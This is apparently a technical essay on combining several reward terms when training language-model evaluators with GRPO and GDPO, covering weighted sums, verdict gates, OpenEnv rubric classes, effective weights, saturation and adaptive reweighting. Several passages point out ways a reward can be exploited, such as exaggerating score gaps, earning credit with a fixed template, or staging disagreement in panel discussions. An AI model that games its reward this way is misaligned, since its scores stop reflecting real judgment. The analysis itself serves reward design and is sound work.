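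As a side effect, the confidence term rewards an evaluator for exaggerating the gap between its scores when it is sure which answer is better but unsure by how much. If the reference scores are 6 and 8, scores of 5 and 9 earn 0.8 for closeness and confidence combined. Scores of 7 and 8 are closer to the reference but earn only 0.6, because the gap between them is too narrow.

Chen and colleagues removed closeness and confidence together, so their ablation can't separate the effect of a useful closeness term from that of a doubtful confidence term. Besides the drop in F1 described earlier, agreement on the human-labelled benchmark fell from 78.28% to 75.78%, precision fell by 5.8 points, and recall fell by 2.1. Rewarding the scores seems to have improved the verdicts as well.

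### Gating on the verdict

A gate withholds the reward of some terms unless a condition is met. Multiplying the whole sum by the verdict result is the strictest version:

$$R = v\,(0.4a + 0.3f + 0.3)$$

A rollout with the wrong verdict now gets a reward of 0, however good its scores are, and one with the right verdict gets between 0.3 and 1. This rule assumes that scores have no value without the right verdict. The table shows the rewards under this rule and both weighted sums for the four rollouts on the sales summary, with GRPO's advantages in brackets.

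| Constructed rollout | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Verdict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2, 5, fail | 1.00 (+1.39) | 1.00 (+1.15) | 1.00 (+1.21) |
| B: 4, 5, fail | 0.80 (+0.28) | 0.90 (+0.82) | 0.80 (+0.77) |
| C: 4, 5, pass | 0.50 (−1.39) | 0.30 (−1.15) | 0 (−0.99) |
| D: 2, 5, pass | 0.70 (−0.28) | 0.40 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.99) |

Under the original weights, D passes a report with a wrong total and loses little reward for it. The methods in the other two columns correct this. The gate also treats C and D alike, although D read the figures correctly and C didn't.

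The drawback of gating on the verdict is that, among wrong verdicts, the reward is as sparse as it was before the designer added the scores. If all four rollouts pass the sales summary, they all earn 0, so the update does not reinforce the ones that noticed the wrong total. On reports where the evaluator reaches the right verdict only 20% of the time, four independent rollouts will all be wrong on 41% of attempts ($0.8^4$), and eight will all be wrong on 17%. However, an ungated reward for the scores would also reinforce the wrong verdicts that came with them. A gate is probably better for an evaluator that already gets a fair share of verdicts right, and a weighted sum with a dominant verdict term is probably better for one that rarely does.

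TIR-Judge, the tool-using evaluator that Xu and colleagues trained, has a gate that works in both directions:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{verdict, format and tool use all correct} \\ 0.1 & \text{verdict correct, but format or tool use at fault} \\ 0 & \text{verdict wrong} \end{cases}$$

The tool condition requires every piece of code to run without errors and allows at most three calls. A wrong verdict earns 0 even if it is well formatted, and a right verdict earns 0.1 instead of 1 if the code crashes once. The effect of this penalty on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0.1 and 0, the advantages are +1.00, +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10, so training discourages a right verdict with a code error almost as strongly as a wrong verdict. But if the other three rollouts are wrong, the one with 0.1 gets +1.73, the same as a perfect rollout would. The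 small reward therefore matters mostly on hard inputs, where a right verdict that fails the tool condition is the best rollout in the group.

Xu and colleagues used 4-billion-parameter models to compare this reward with one that adds the terms. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the version trained without examples from a stronger model.

| Benchmark | Scoring one answer: gated / added | Comparing two: gated / added |
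|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 69.8% / 66.5% | 76.3% / 71.6% |
| IFBench | 65.9% / 63.0% | 70.3% / 72.0% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 61.5% / 61.1% | 70.8% / 68.7% |
| RewardBench | 77.3% / 76.0% | 86.7% / 85.4% |
| RM-Bench | 72.8% / 63.4% | 80.8% / 80.0% |
| JudgeBench | 70.4% / 68.6% | 73.7% / 72.0% |

A second version, which first learned from a stronger model's examples, gave similar results. Across both versions, the gated reward did better in 22 of 24 comparisons. Both exceptions were on paired answers in IFBench, a test of instruction-following. Many of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but their direction is consistent. One likely reason is that adding the terms gives wrong verdicts partial credit for format and tool use. With equal weights, a wrong verdict in the right tags with working code would earn two thirds of the maximum. The comparison is better evidence against that kind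 of credit than against adding terms in general, because format and tool use are much weaker signs of a good judgment than an accuracy score is.

### Gating on the format and adding small terms

A gate on the format is easier to defend, because software can't use an answer that it can't read. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adjudicate*, combined one with a weighted sum. Their evaluator, the Verifier, decides whether a product matches a shopper's search. It reads reports from three fixed models, which cover the product's attributes, the shopper's intent and the platform's rules, and picks one of seven labels. Two of the labels are relevant ("strongly relevant" and "substitute") and five name a kind of mismatch. If the three models disagree, the Verifier asks each of them a question, reads their revised reports and decides again. The main part of the reward is

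$$R = 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{fmt}}\,(0.8\,r_{\text{res}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{reason}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if a parser can read a valid label and 0 otherwise. The result term $r_{\text{res}}$ is 1 for the exact label, 0.65 for a wrong label on the correct side of the relevant/irrelevant divide, and 0 for a label on the wrong side. The reasoning term $r_{\text{reason}}$ averages two checks: whether the label in the written conclusion matches the final one, and whether the text completes the required steps, covers all three reports and ends with a conclusion. Once every output is readable, the format term adds the same 0.1 to every reward, which cancels when the advantages are computed.

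The partial credit of 0.65 changes what the Verifier should answer when it is unsure. Suppose it gives a product a 30% chance of being strongly relevant and a 14% chance of each mismatch. If only exact labels counted, "strongly relevant" would be the best answer, despite a 70% chance that the product is irrelevant. With the partial credit, answering with any of the mismatches has an expected $r_{\text{res}}$ of about 0.50, compared with 0.30 for "strongly relevant". This reward suits a shop that mainly wants to keep irrelevant products out of its results.

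A do-nothing baseline that always answers "strongly relevant" would average 0.52 on $r_{\text{res}}$, because about 51% of the pairs are strongly relevant and 1% are substitutes. The reasoning checks test form, so a fixed template could satisfy them. Together, the fixed answer and template would earn about 0.61, before any reward for the debate.

When the three models disagree, Shu and colleagues add several smaller amounts:

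- 0.05 if the Verifier's first decision was right
- up to 0.05 for questions that are long enough and cite words from the search or the product title
- −0.1 for a missing question or one of the wrong length, and −0.1 for a question that gives away the Verifier's own opinion
- up to 0.1 for the models' revised labels, where correcting a wrong label counts 1, keeping a right one 0.3 and abandoning a right one −1, averaged over the three models

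Even amounts this small add up. An exact final label earns at least about 0.63 and a label on the wrong side at most 0.40, so the exact label always scores higher. But a near miss can earn up to 0.92 after a productive debate, more than an exact label after a badly run one. To prevent this, the range of the extra terms has to stay below the smallest gap the designer wants to protect, which here is the 0.28 between an exact label and a near miss.

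In the ablation, removing the reasoning checks lowered accuracy over the seven labels from 83.34% to 82.61%, and removing the debate terms lowered it to 82.67%. With 18,710 test pairs, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.3 points. The 0.7-point drops are therefore probably larger than sampling error, but they could still come from ordinary variation between training runs. The small terms may help a little, but most of the accuracy comes from the result term.

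### Products, minimums and strict priority

Some designers want every part to be good and don't accept trades at all. A product and a minimum both express that:

$$R = a \cdot f \cdot v \qquad\qquad R = \min(a, f, v)$$

When the parts are multiplied, improving one raises the reward more if the others are good. If the verdict is right, moving the accuracy score one point closer to its label adds 0.25 to the reward when $f$ is 1 but only 0.125 when $f$ is 0.5. The product suits parts that are useless without each other, but it works badly with strict scoring rules. If each term required an exact match, an evaluator that got each score right half the time and the verdict right 80% of the time would earn a reward on only one rollout in five, assuming independent errors.

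Under the minimum, the reward equals the lowest part. If $a$ is 0.5, raising $f$ from 0.75 to 1 doesn't change the reward. This is a reasonable way to stop an evaluator from neglecting its weakest skill, but it discards information about the other parts. Because $v$ is 0 or 1, the minimum is equivalent to a verdict gate on the lower of $a$ and $f$.

Strict priority ranks rollouts by verdict first, then uses the accuracy score to separate those that tie, and then the instruction-following score. It assumes that no improvement lower down can ever justify a loss higher up. On the example's five-level scores, a weighted sum can reproduce it exactly:

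$$R = \frac{25v + 20a + 4f}{49}$$

A correct verdict adds 25 to the total, more than the 24 available from both scores combined. Each point of accuracy adds 5, more than the 4 available from instruction-following. As shares of the maximum total of 49, the verdict, accuracy and instruction-following terms have weights of about 0.51, 0.41 and 0.08, so one more point of instruction-following adds only 0.02. If the scores used a finer scale, the lower terms would add almost nothing.

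That makes strict priority awkward as a GRPO reward but good for choosing training examples, where only the order matters. Shu and colleagues generated 16 attempts per input, ranked those with the exact label by total reward, and kept up to eight for later training. Xu and colleagues did something similar between rounds of reinforcement learning. They kept the attempt with the fewest tool calls among those with a correct verdict, valid format and working code, and broke ties by length.

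The table compares the rules on the constructed example. The averages in the last two columns assume that errors on the scores and the verdict are independent.

| Rule | Wrong verdict, perfect scores | Right verdict, worthless scores | Always "3, 3, pass" | Reads the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Verdict gate | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
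| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Strict priority | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Each rule has its own scale, so the figures are only comparable within a row. The product has the widest gap between reading and not reading, but it gives the same reward to a right verdict with worthless scores as to a wrong verdict. For an evaluator whose verdict decides what happens to a report, the verdict gate seems the best of the five, provided the evaluator isn't wrong on most of its inputs.

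### When the verdict follows from the scores

The verdict often follows from the scores, although it has counted as separate information so far. Suppose the company passes a report if both scores are at least 3. The verdict label then adds nothing to the score labels, and an evaluator that follows the rule can lose reward twice for one mistake. On the sales summary, where the correct accuracy score is 2, answering 1 reduces the reward by 0.1 under the original weights. Answering 3 reduces it by 0.4, because it also changes the verdict from "fail" to "pass". Near the pass mark, the accuracy score therefore has a much higher effective weight than its nominal 0.4.

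A designer may want double counting, since an error that changes the outcome does more harm than one that doesn't. It is a problem only if the designer assumes the weights show how much each part matters.

The scoring rule affects whether the terms agree. Suppose the verdict depends only on the accuracy score. Under absolute error, the best score is the median of the evaluator's beliefs, and the median is 3 or more exactly when a pass is the more likely verdict. Exact match doesn't guarantee that the two answers agree. Under that rule, the unsure evaluator from the earlier example, with a 45% chance of a 5 and a 55% chance of a 1 or a 2, would do best to answer 5 for accuracy and "fail" for the verdict, even though those answers contradict each other.

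If a rule fully determines the verdict from the scores, it is simpler to compute the verdict in code than to have the evaluator output it. Chen and colleagues do this for JudgeLRM, whose ranking comes from its two scores and so can't contradict them. A separate verdict makes sense when it contains information that the scores leave out, for example when a reviewer fails an otherwise good report because it names a confidential client. The evaluator must then be able to output "5, 5, fail", and a term that rewards consistency between the scores and the verdict would train it not to.

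### Building the rule in software

OpenEnv, an open-source library for building reinforcement-learning environments, includes several of these rules. In OpenEnv, a "rubric" is any component that computes a reward, not a written grading guide. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the library, suggests `WeightedSum` for independent criteria that each contribute to the score and `Gate` for hard constraints. `WeightedSum` rejects weights that don't add up to 1. `Gate` returns 0 if the score inside it is below a threshold and otherwise returns that score unchanged. The default threshold is 1.0, according to Hugging Face's *Core API* reference.

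Despite its name, `Gate` zeroes only the component it wraps, not the whole reward. Putting the verdict in a `Gate` inside a `WeightedSum` therefore leaves the constructed reward unchanged, and a wrong verdict with perfect scores still earns 0.70. The tutorial's logging demonstration contains a small example of this, a `WeightedSum` that combines a gated compilation check, a test score and a style score with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A program that doesn't compile and passes no tests could still earn 0.3 for tidy spacing.

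To make the verdict control everything, the designer has to put the gate in front of the sum with a third container, `Sequential`:

`Sequential(Gate(verdict), WeightedSum([accuracy, instruction_following, verdict], [0.4, 0.3, 0.3]))`

`Sequential` runs its components in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them does. In the source code from Hugging Face, it returns the last component's score if none is zero. Components that score 0.25, 0.5 and 1 therefore give 1, whereas multiplying them would give 0.125. It stops early only at exactly zero, so a verdict term that gives −1 for a wrong answer wouldn't stop it unless a `Gate` turned the −1 into 0 first.

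The library stores each component's latest score, and the training code can log the scores separately without changing the reward. Separate logs are useful under any of the rules because a total of 0.70 can come from an evaluator with perfect scores and a wrong verdict, or from one that reads nothing. But components that `Sequential` skips leave no new score in the log. With a verdict gate, the designer also has to compute the two score terms outside the gate to see how the evaluator scores reports it gives the wrong verdict.

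## How the training algorithm changes the weights

The weights in the constructed reward (0.4 for accuracy, 0.3 for instruction-following and 0.3 for the verdict) determine each rollout's total. But GRPO updates the evaluator from advantages, which depend only on how the rollouts in a group differ. On the sales summary, all four rollouts give the correct 5 for instruction-following, so that term does not affect the update.

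To see how much influence the other terms have, we can split the advantage into one piece per term:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\, z_{k,i}$$

Here $w_k$ is the written weight of term $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that term within the group, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. The last factor, $z_{k,i}$, is the number of standard deviations by which rollout $i$ is above the group average on term $k$. The fraction in front of it is the term's effective weight.

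| Term (constructed, sales summary) | Written weight | Spread in the group | Weight × spread | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Instruction-following score | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

The verdict has a lower weight than the accuracy score in the reward formula but a higher effective weight, because its reward varies more between rollouts. Two rollouts get the verdict fully right and two get it fully wrong, while the accuracy scores are either exact or two points off.

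A reward term is saturated when nearly all rollouts earn the same reward on it. For a right-or-wrong term that a share $p$ of rollouts gets right, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half succeed, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. Under GRPO, a term therefore loses influence as the evaluator masters it. A term that the evaluator always gets wrong has just as little influence, because its reward doesn't vary.

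Guessing has the opposite effect. If the evaluator picked its instruction-following score for the sales summary at random, that term would have a spread of about 0.35. Its weight times its spread would be 0.11, slightly more than for the accuracy score. This randomness averages out over many inputs, but until then it adds noise to what the evaluator learns about verdicts.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for large groups. If the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals that term's weighted spread divided by the spread of the total. If they are correlated, the covariances matter too, and a term's correlation with the advantage can be negative. Suppose the weighted spreads are 0.10 and 0.15, as in the table, and the two terms have a correlation of −0.8. The correlation between the first term and the advantage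 is then −0.22, so training pushes that term down even though its written weight is positive.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for translation accuracy and one for readability. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered translation accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and got a readability score of 0.99. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the team normalised each reward separately, the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

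Small terms can also become large, as the credit of 0.1 for abstaining did. If the rollouts tie on every other term, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the small term's weight. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. The agents got an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, this was almost the only difference in reward between attempts. Wang set the extra reward's coefficient to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and the success rate ended at 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to its level without the extra reward.

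The same algebra applies to evaluators, although these agents were not evaluators. Reducing the weight of a bad term therefore does little to limit its effect, at least on inputs where the evaluator always reaches the same verdict.

### Normalising each term separately

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) changes the order of the steps. GRPO adds the terms and then normalises the total. GDPO, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed at Nvidia, normalises each term within the group, applies the weights and then adds:

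$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so adding terms doesn't make the updates larger. Ichihara and colleagues proposed the same separate normalisation a few months earlier, without the weights or the batch step.

The argument for GDPO starts with an example that has two rollouts per group and two reward terms, each worth 0 or 1. The rollouts' totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, although the better rollout in the second group succeeded on both terms. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second. (Liu and colleagues report magnitudes of 0.71 and 1.41 because they use the standard deviation that divides by $n-1$.) GDPO distinguishes the groups only because the total of 2 comes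 from two terms. If it came from a single term worth 0 or 2, GDPO would give −1 and +1, as GRPO does.

Another example from Liu and colleagues is wrong. Three rollouts each have a total reward of 1, with scores of 1, 1, 0 on the first term and 0, 0, 1 on the second. They say GDPO gives these rollouts non-zero advantages where GRPO gives zeros. The advantages on each term are non-zero, but those on the second term are the negatives of those on the first, so with equal weights they sum to zero.

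Whether equal totals should get equal advantages is also debatable. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO treats all reward combinations with the same weighted sum alike, and that normalising each term separately generally doesn't. But a designer who set the weights so that three points of accuracy error count as much as a wrong verdict wanted those combinations to be treated alike. Under GDPO, the number of points that count as much as a wrong verdict depends on how much each term happens to vary in the group.

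On the sales summary, this changes the ranking:

| Constructed rollout | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2, 5, fail | +1.39 | +0.70 |
| B: 4, 5, fail | +0.28 | −0.10 |
| C: 4, 5, pass | −1.39 | −0.70 |
| D: 2, 5, pass | −0.28 | +0.10 |

GDPO rescales the accuracy and verdict terms to the same spread, so their weights of 0.4 and 0.3 now set their relative influence. Training therefore reinforces D, which passed a faulty report, and discourages B, which correctly failed it. A designer who switches from GRPO to GDPO should choose the weights again.

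A verdict weight larger than the sum of the other weights is also no longer sufficient. After normalisation, a right verdict is at least 2 standard deviations above a wrong one. On any other term, the best and worst rollouts in a group of $G$ can be up to $\sqrt{2G}$ standard deviations apart, when one rollout is at each end and the rest are midway between them. The verdict's weight therefore has to exceed $\sqrt{G/2}$ times the sum of the others. In a group of eight, that is twice the sum, so a verdict weight of 0.6 is too small when the other two weights are 0.2 each.

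A verdict gate avoids the problem by multiplying both scores by the verdict result before normalising them. A wrong verdict then has the lowest possible value on every term, so a right verdict gets the higher advantage however the terms are weighted.

Separate normalisation has a side effect on terms that are nearly saturated. Suppose seven of eight rollouts pass a format check and one fails. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the failure gets an advantage of about −2.65 on that term and each pass gets +0.38. Now suppose the verdicts split evenly and the badly formatted rollout has the right one. With equal weights on format and verdict, the sums are as follows:

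| Constructed rollout in a group of eight | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good format (three rollouts) | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| Right verdict, bad format (one rollout) | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Wrong verdict, good format (four rollouts) | −0.77 | −0.62 |

GRPO discourages the badly formatted rollout as much as a wrong verdict, while GDPO discourages it more than twice as much. A failure's advantage is more negative when failures are rarer in its group, and a single failure among $G$ rollouts gets $-\sqrt{G-1}$. As the pass rate rises, the format term loses influence only because fewer groups contain a failure. At a pass rate of 99%, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts still contain one.

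Despite this, the results for GDPO are mostly good. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format, and averaged the results over five runs. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.81% accuracy and formatted 80.66% of outputs correctly, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% for GRPO. Its advantage on the 3-billion-parameter model was smaller, at 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which had fixed the training of Wang's agents, reached 29.26% accuracy on the smaller model, and none of its outputs had the correct format.

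*Two is better than one* (2026) also compares the two orders and reports better results on grade-school maths when each term is normalised separately. The contrary evidence is a short log in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs. None of the four GDPO variants in the log beat a single gated reward, but one was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results reflect those implementations as much as the method. *What Broke & Why* recommends gating the lesser terms behind correctness.

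An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports that advice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers.

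| AIME results | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ungated length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ungated length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of GDPO and a gate made the model more accurate than it was before training. With the gate, changing the length weight also had a steadier effect. An evaluator's format term probably resembles the length limit, since it is easy to satisfy and barely indicates whether the judgment is right.

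### JudgePanel's four terms

JudgePanel is a useful test because it applies GDPO to an evaluator. Qian and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write out a panel discussion before choosing between two answers. Three imaginary speakers each give a verdict. If they disagree, they discuss and may change their votes, and if they still disagree, a final judge decides. The model was first trained to imitate about 8,500 discussions that larger models had written and that ended in the right verdict. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with four reward terms.

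| Term | Situation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Right final verdict | 1.0 |
| | Wrong, but the last vote before it had a right majority | 0.7 |
| | Wrong, but the first vote had a right majority | 0.5 |
| | Wrong, but at least one speaker began with the right verdict | 0.3 |
| | Wrong in every other case | 0 |
| Discussion | No discussion, speakers unanimous, right verdict | 1.0 |
| | No discussion, speakers unanimous, wrong verdict | 0 |
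| | No discussion although the speakers disagreed | 0.2 |
| | Discussion whose votes the parser can't read | 0.2 |
| | Discussion, at least one vote changed, right verdict | 1.0 |
| | Discussion, at least one vote changed, wrong verdict | 0.3 |
| | Discussion, no vote changed | 0.3 |
| Efficiency | Right verdict, unanimous, no discussion | 1.0 |
| | Right verdict after discussion corrected the panel | 0.8 |
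| | Right verdict in every other case | 0.3 |
| | Wrong verdict after discussion overturned a right majority | −0.3 |
| | Wrong verdict in every other case | 0 |
| Format | Weighted share of checks on tags, speakers' fields and discussion structure | 0 to 1 |

The discussion and efficiency terms mostly reward the right verdict again, with added conditions. When a panel discusses and gets the verdict right, the discussion reward is 1.0 if a vote changed and 0.3 if none did, so training can reward the model for staging a disagreement.

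The starting weights are 5 for outcome, 2 for discussion and 2 for format. Qian and colleagues list no weight for efficiency, so $e$ stands for it here. If the terms were simply added, a right verdict would earn at least $1.3 + 0.3e$ more than a wrong one with equally good formatting. Apart from format, the worst right verdict earns $5 + 0.4 + 0.3e$ and comes from a panel that disagreed and skipped the discussion. The best wrong verdict earns $3.5 + 0.6 = 4.1$ and comes from a panel whose discussion moved it to the right answer before the final judge overruled it.

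Format can reverse this, because it is worth up to 2 points. A wrong verdict with perfect format earns more than a right verdict that fails every format check, unless $e$ is above about 2.3. The main reason is the generous 0.7 for a near miss, which leaves only 1.5 points between the best wrong outcome and a right one, although the outcome weight is 5.

JudgePanel normalises each term before adding them, so the guarantee from the plain-addition calculation does not extend to its advantages. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four have an outcome reward of 1, three have 0 and one has 0.7, and that a single rollout fails the format check. The difference between 1 and 0.7 is about 0.65 standard deviations, or 3.3 after multiplying by the weight of 5. The format failure lowers the score by about 3.0 standard deviations, or 6.0 after weighting. If the rollout that fails the format check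 has a correct verdict, it would stay above the 0.7 rollout only if the other two terms made up the difference.

### Weights that change during training

Qian and colleagues found that the format term saturated after about 50 steps, while the others kept improving throughout training. Their answer is AdaReward, which changes the weights every five steps. It compares each term's average reward $\bar R_k$ with a target $\rho_k$ and computes a proposed weight:

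$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 + \alpha\,(\rho_k - \bar R_k))$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 0.5 for a term below its target and 0.1 for a term above it. AdaReward then clips the proposed weight $\tilde w_k$ to fixed bounds and sets the new weight to $0.3\,w_k + 0.7\,\tilde w_k$.

| Term | Target | Starting weight | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.95 | 5 | 3 to 10 |
| Discussion | 0.85 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
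| Efficiency | 0.85 | not listed | 1 to 4 |
| Format | 0.99 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Suppose the average outcome reward is 0.75. The gap is 0.20, the proposed weight is 5.5 and the new weight is 5.35. If the gap stayed the same, the weight would grow by 7% at each update and reach its limit of 10 after a little over 50 steps.

Saturated terms lose hardly any weight. Format can exceed its target by at most 0.01, so its weight falls by at most 0.07% per update, and halving it would take almost 5,000 steps. AdaReward reduces format's relative influence almost entirely by raising the other weights. If those terms stay below their targets, their weights climb to the upper bounds and stay there. Efficiency seems likely to stay below its target of 0.85, because a right verdict after discussion earns at most 0.8. If the other terms did too, the weights would end up fixed, perhaps at 10 for outcome, 4 each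 for discussion and efficiency, and 2 for format. A run with those weights from the start would show whether adapting them helps, but the ablations don't include one.

GDPO's batch step also weakens one of Qian and colleagues' arguments for AdaReward, that with fixed weights a saturated term's weight can't move to the harder terms. The step already rescales whatever variation is left, so if format is the same in every rollout, the advantages are identical whether its weight is 2 or 0. Any benefit has to come from changing the balance among the terms that still vary.

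The table shows the verdict accuracy that Qian and colleagues report on two benchmarks, before further tuning for each benchmark's domain. The best RewardBench result comes first.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: adaptive weights with GDPO | 91.33% | 87.54% |
| Adaptive weights with GRPO | 89.98% | 85.64% |
| Fixed weights with GDPO | 89.74% | 84.98% |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 89.53% | 83.77% |
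| Full method without the format term | 89.01% | 85.58% |
| Full method without the efficiency term | 88.64% | 85.16% |
| Full method without the discussion term | 88.24% | 84.74% |
| Fixed weights with GRPO | 87.45% | 83.98% |

GRPO with fixed weights made the evaluator about two points worse on RewardBench than imitation alone. GDPO with fixed weights was 0.2 points better than imitation, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.5 points in each figure on 2,985 examples. Adaptive weights improved results by 1.6 to 2.6 points under both algorithms. With them, GRPO scored slightly higher than GDPO with fixed weights on both benchmarks, so a designer who can't easily change the algorithm might still gain from better weights.

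These conclusions are tentative. Qian and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and training runs of this kind can easily differ by a point or more. Oddly, removing any one of the three terms made the evaluator worse on RewardBench than it had been before reinforcement learning. Either each term matters that much, which would make the full reward fragile, or the differences are partly noise. There is also no run with the verdict alone as the reward, so the table can't show whether the elaborate terms beat a simple one.

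The figures also exclude outputs the parser couldn't read. If the adaptive version produced 1.7% more unreadable outputs than the fixed one, its lead on RewardBench would disappear once those counted as wrong. This matters most for the run without a format term, where the reward did the least to keep outputs readable. The RM-Bench results suggest that the choice of denominator matters. Qian and colleagues report that the main model was right in both orders of the answers on 89.54% of pairs, but that only 87.54% of its verdicts were right overall. The first number can't be higher than the second if both cover the same pairs.

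Another approach is to reduce each term's weight directly as its average reward nears the maximum. SA-MRPO, introduced in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each GDPO weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the term's average reward as a share of its possible range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\gamma = 1$, a format term that averages 0.98 keeps 2% of its weight, while a verdict term that averages 0.70 keeps 30%. The rare format failure with an advantage of −2.65 then contributes only −0.05 to the sum. Unlike AdaReward, SA-MRPO acts on nearly saturated terms immediately.

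In maths experiments, SA-MRPO improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on one competition. Most of these figures come from one training run per setting, and none of the models was an evaluator.

The discount also treats any gap between a term's average reward and its maximum as room for improvement. If half of the accuracy labels are off by one point, a perfect evaluator averages 0.875 under absolute error, so the term permanently keeps an eighth of its weight even though the evaluator has nothing left to learn. A term that the evaluator always fails keeps its full weight but produces no advantages. A mastered skill can also decline while its weight is close to zero, because the weight recovers only after the average has fallen. A minimum weight like AdaReward's therefore seems a sensible addition.

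### Saturation in a full training run

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, published unusually clear curves for the separate terms of a reward. InternReviewer reads a scientific paper, searches for related work and writes a peer review. It gives no verdict, so it is only a partial match for the evaluators here. Its reward adds the following terms without weights:

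- similarity in meaning to a human review, as a separate model scores it, squeezed into a range of −2 to 2
- format, up to 1.5, for including all the required sections and staying within a set length
- tool use, worth 1 for a moderate number of searches, −1 for none and −0.6 otherwise
- citations, made up of a check that the citations in the text match the reference list and a check that every reference appeared in the search results, with a penalty of −1 if even one didn't

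The algorithm normalises the total reward within each group, as GRPO does. The table shows how the average reward changes over about 800 steps and lists the two citation checks separately.

| InternReviewer's terms | Before training | Around step 100 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.49 | close to 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Tool use | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Citations match the list | −0.93 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
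| References are real search results | −0.82 | still rising | 0.86 |
| Similarity to a human review (raw score) | −2.36 | still rising | −0.91 |

The total reward rose steeply for 100 steps and then slowly, because three of the five rows had nearly reached their final values by then. But the check for invented references, arguably the most important for a reviewer, kept improving for almost the whole run. Someone with a limited budget who watched only the total might have thought training was almost finished at step 100 and stopped too early.

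Unlike format and tool use, the match between citations and the reference list levelled off at 0.79, below the maximum of 1 and slightly below its value at step 100. Su and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to rare formatting cases. A term like this still varies between rollouts, so it keeps affecting the update even though it improves little.

Su and colleagues argue against removing saturated terms, because the model could lose its format or its search habits if a rollout without them happened to score well. They didn't test this with an ablation, but the arithmetic supports their argument. When the total reward is normalised within the group, a term that every rollout satisfies has no influence, but it regains influence as soon as one rollout fails. Keeping the term therefore has almost no downside. The downside is greater under GDPO, because rare failures produce large advantages.

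The reward terms can also rise without the model's output getting much better. Human annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the untrained model's reviews.

### What to log and when to reweight

The average reward of each term is the obvious thing to log, but it can't show how much influence the term has. For that, the designer needs the term's standard deviation within each group, averaged over the batch. The spread over the whole batch is a poor substitute, because it mixes in differences between easy and hard reports. A log for the constructed evaluator, now with a small format term, might look like this late in training:

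| Term (constructed log) | Written weight | Average reward | Spread within groups | Share of weight × spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 2% |
| Accuracy score | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 31% |
| Instruction-following score | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 34% |
| Verdict | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 33% |

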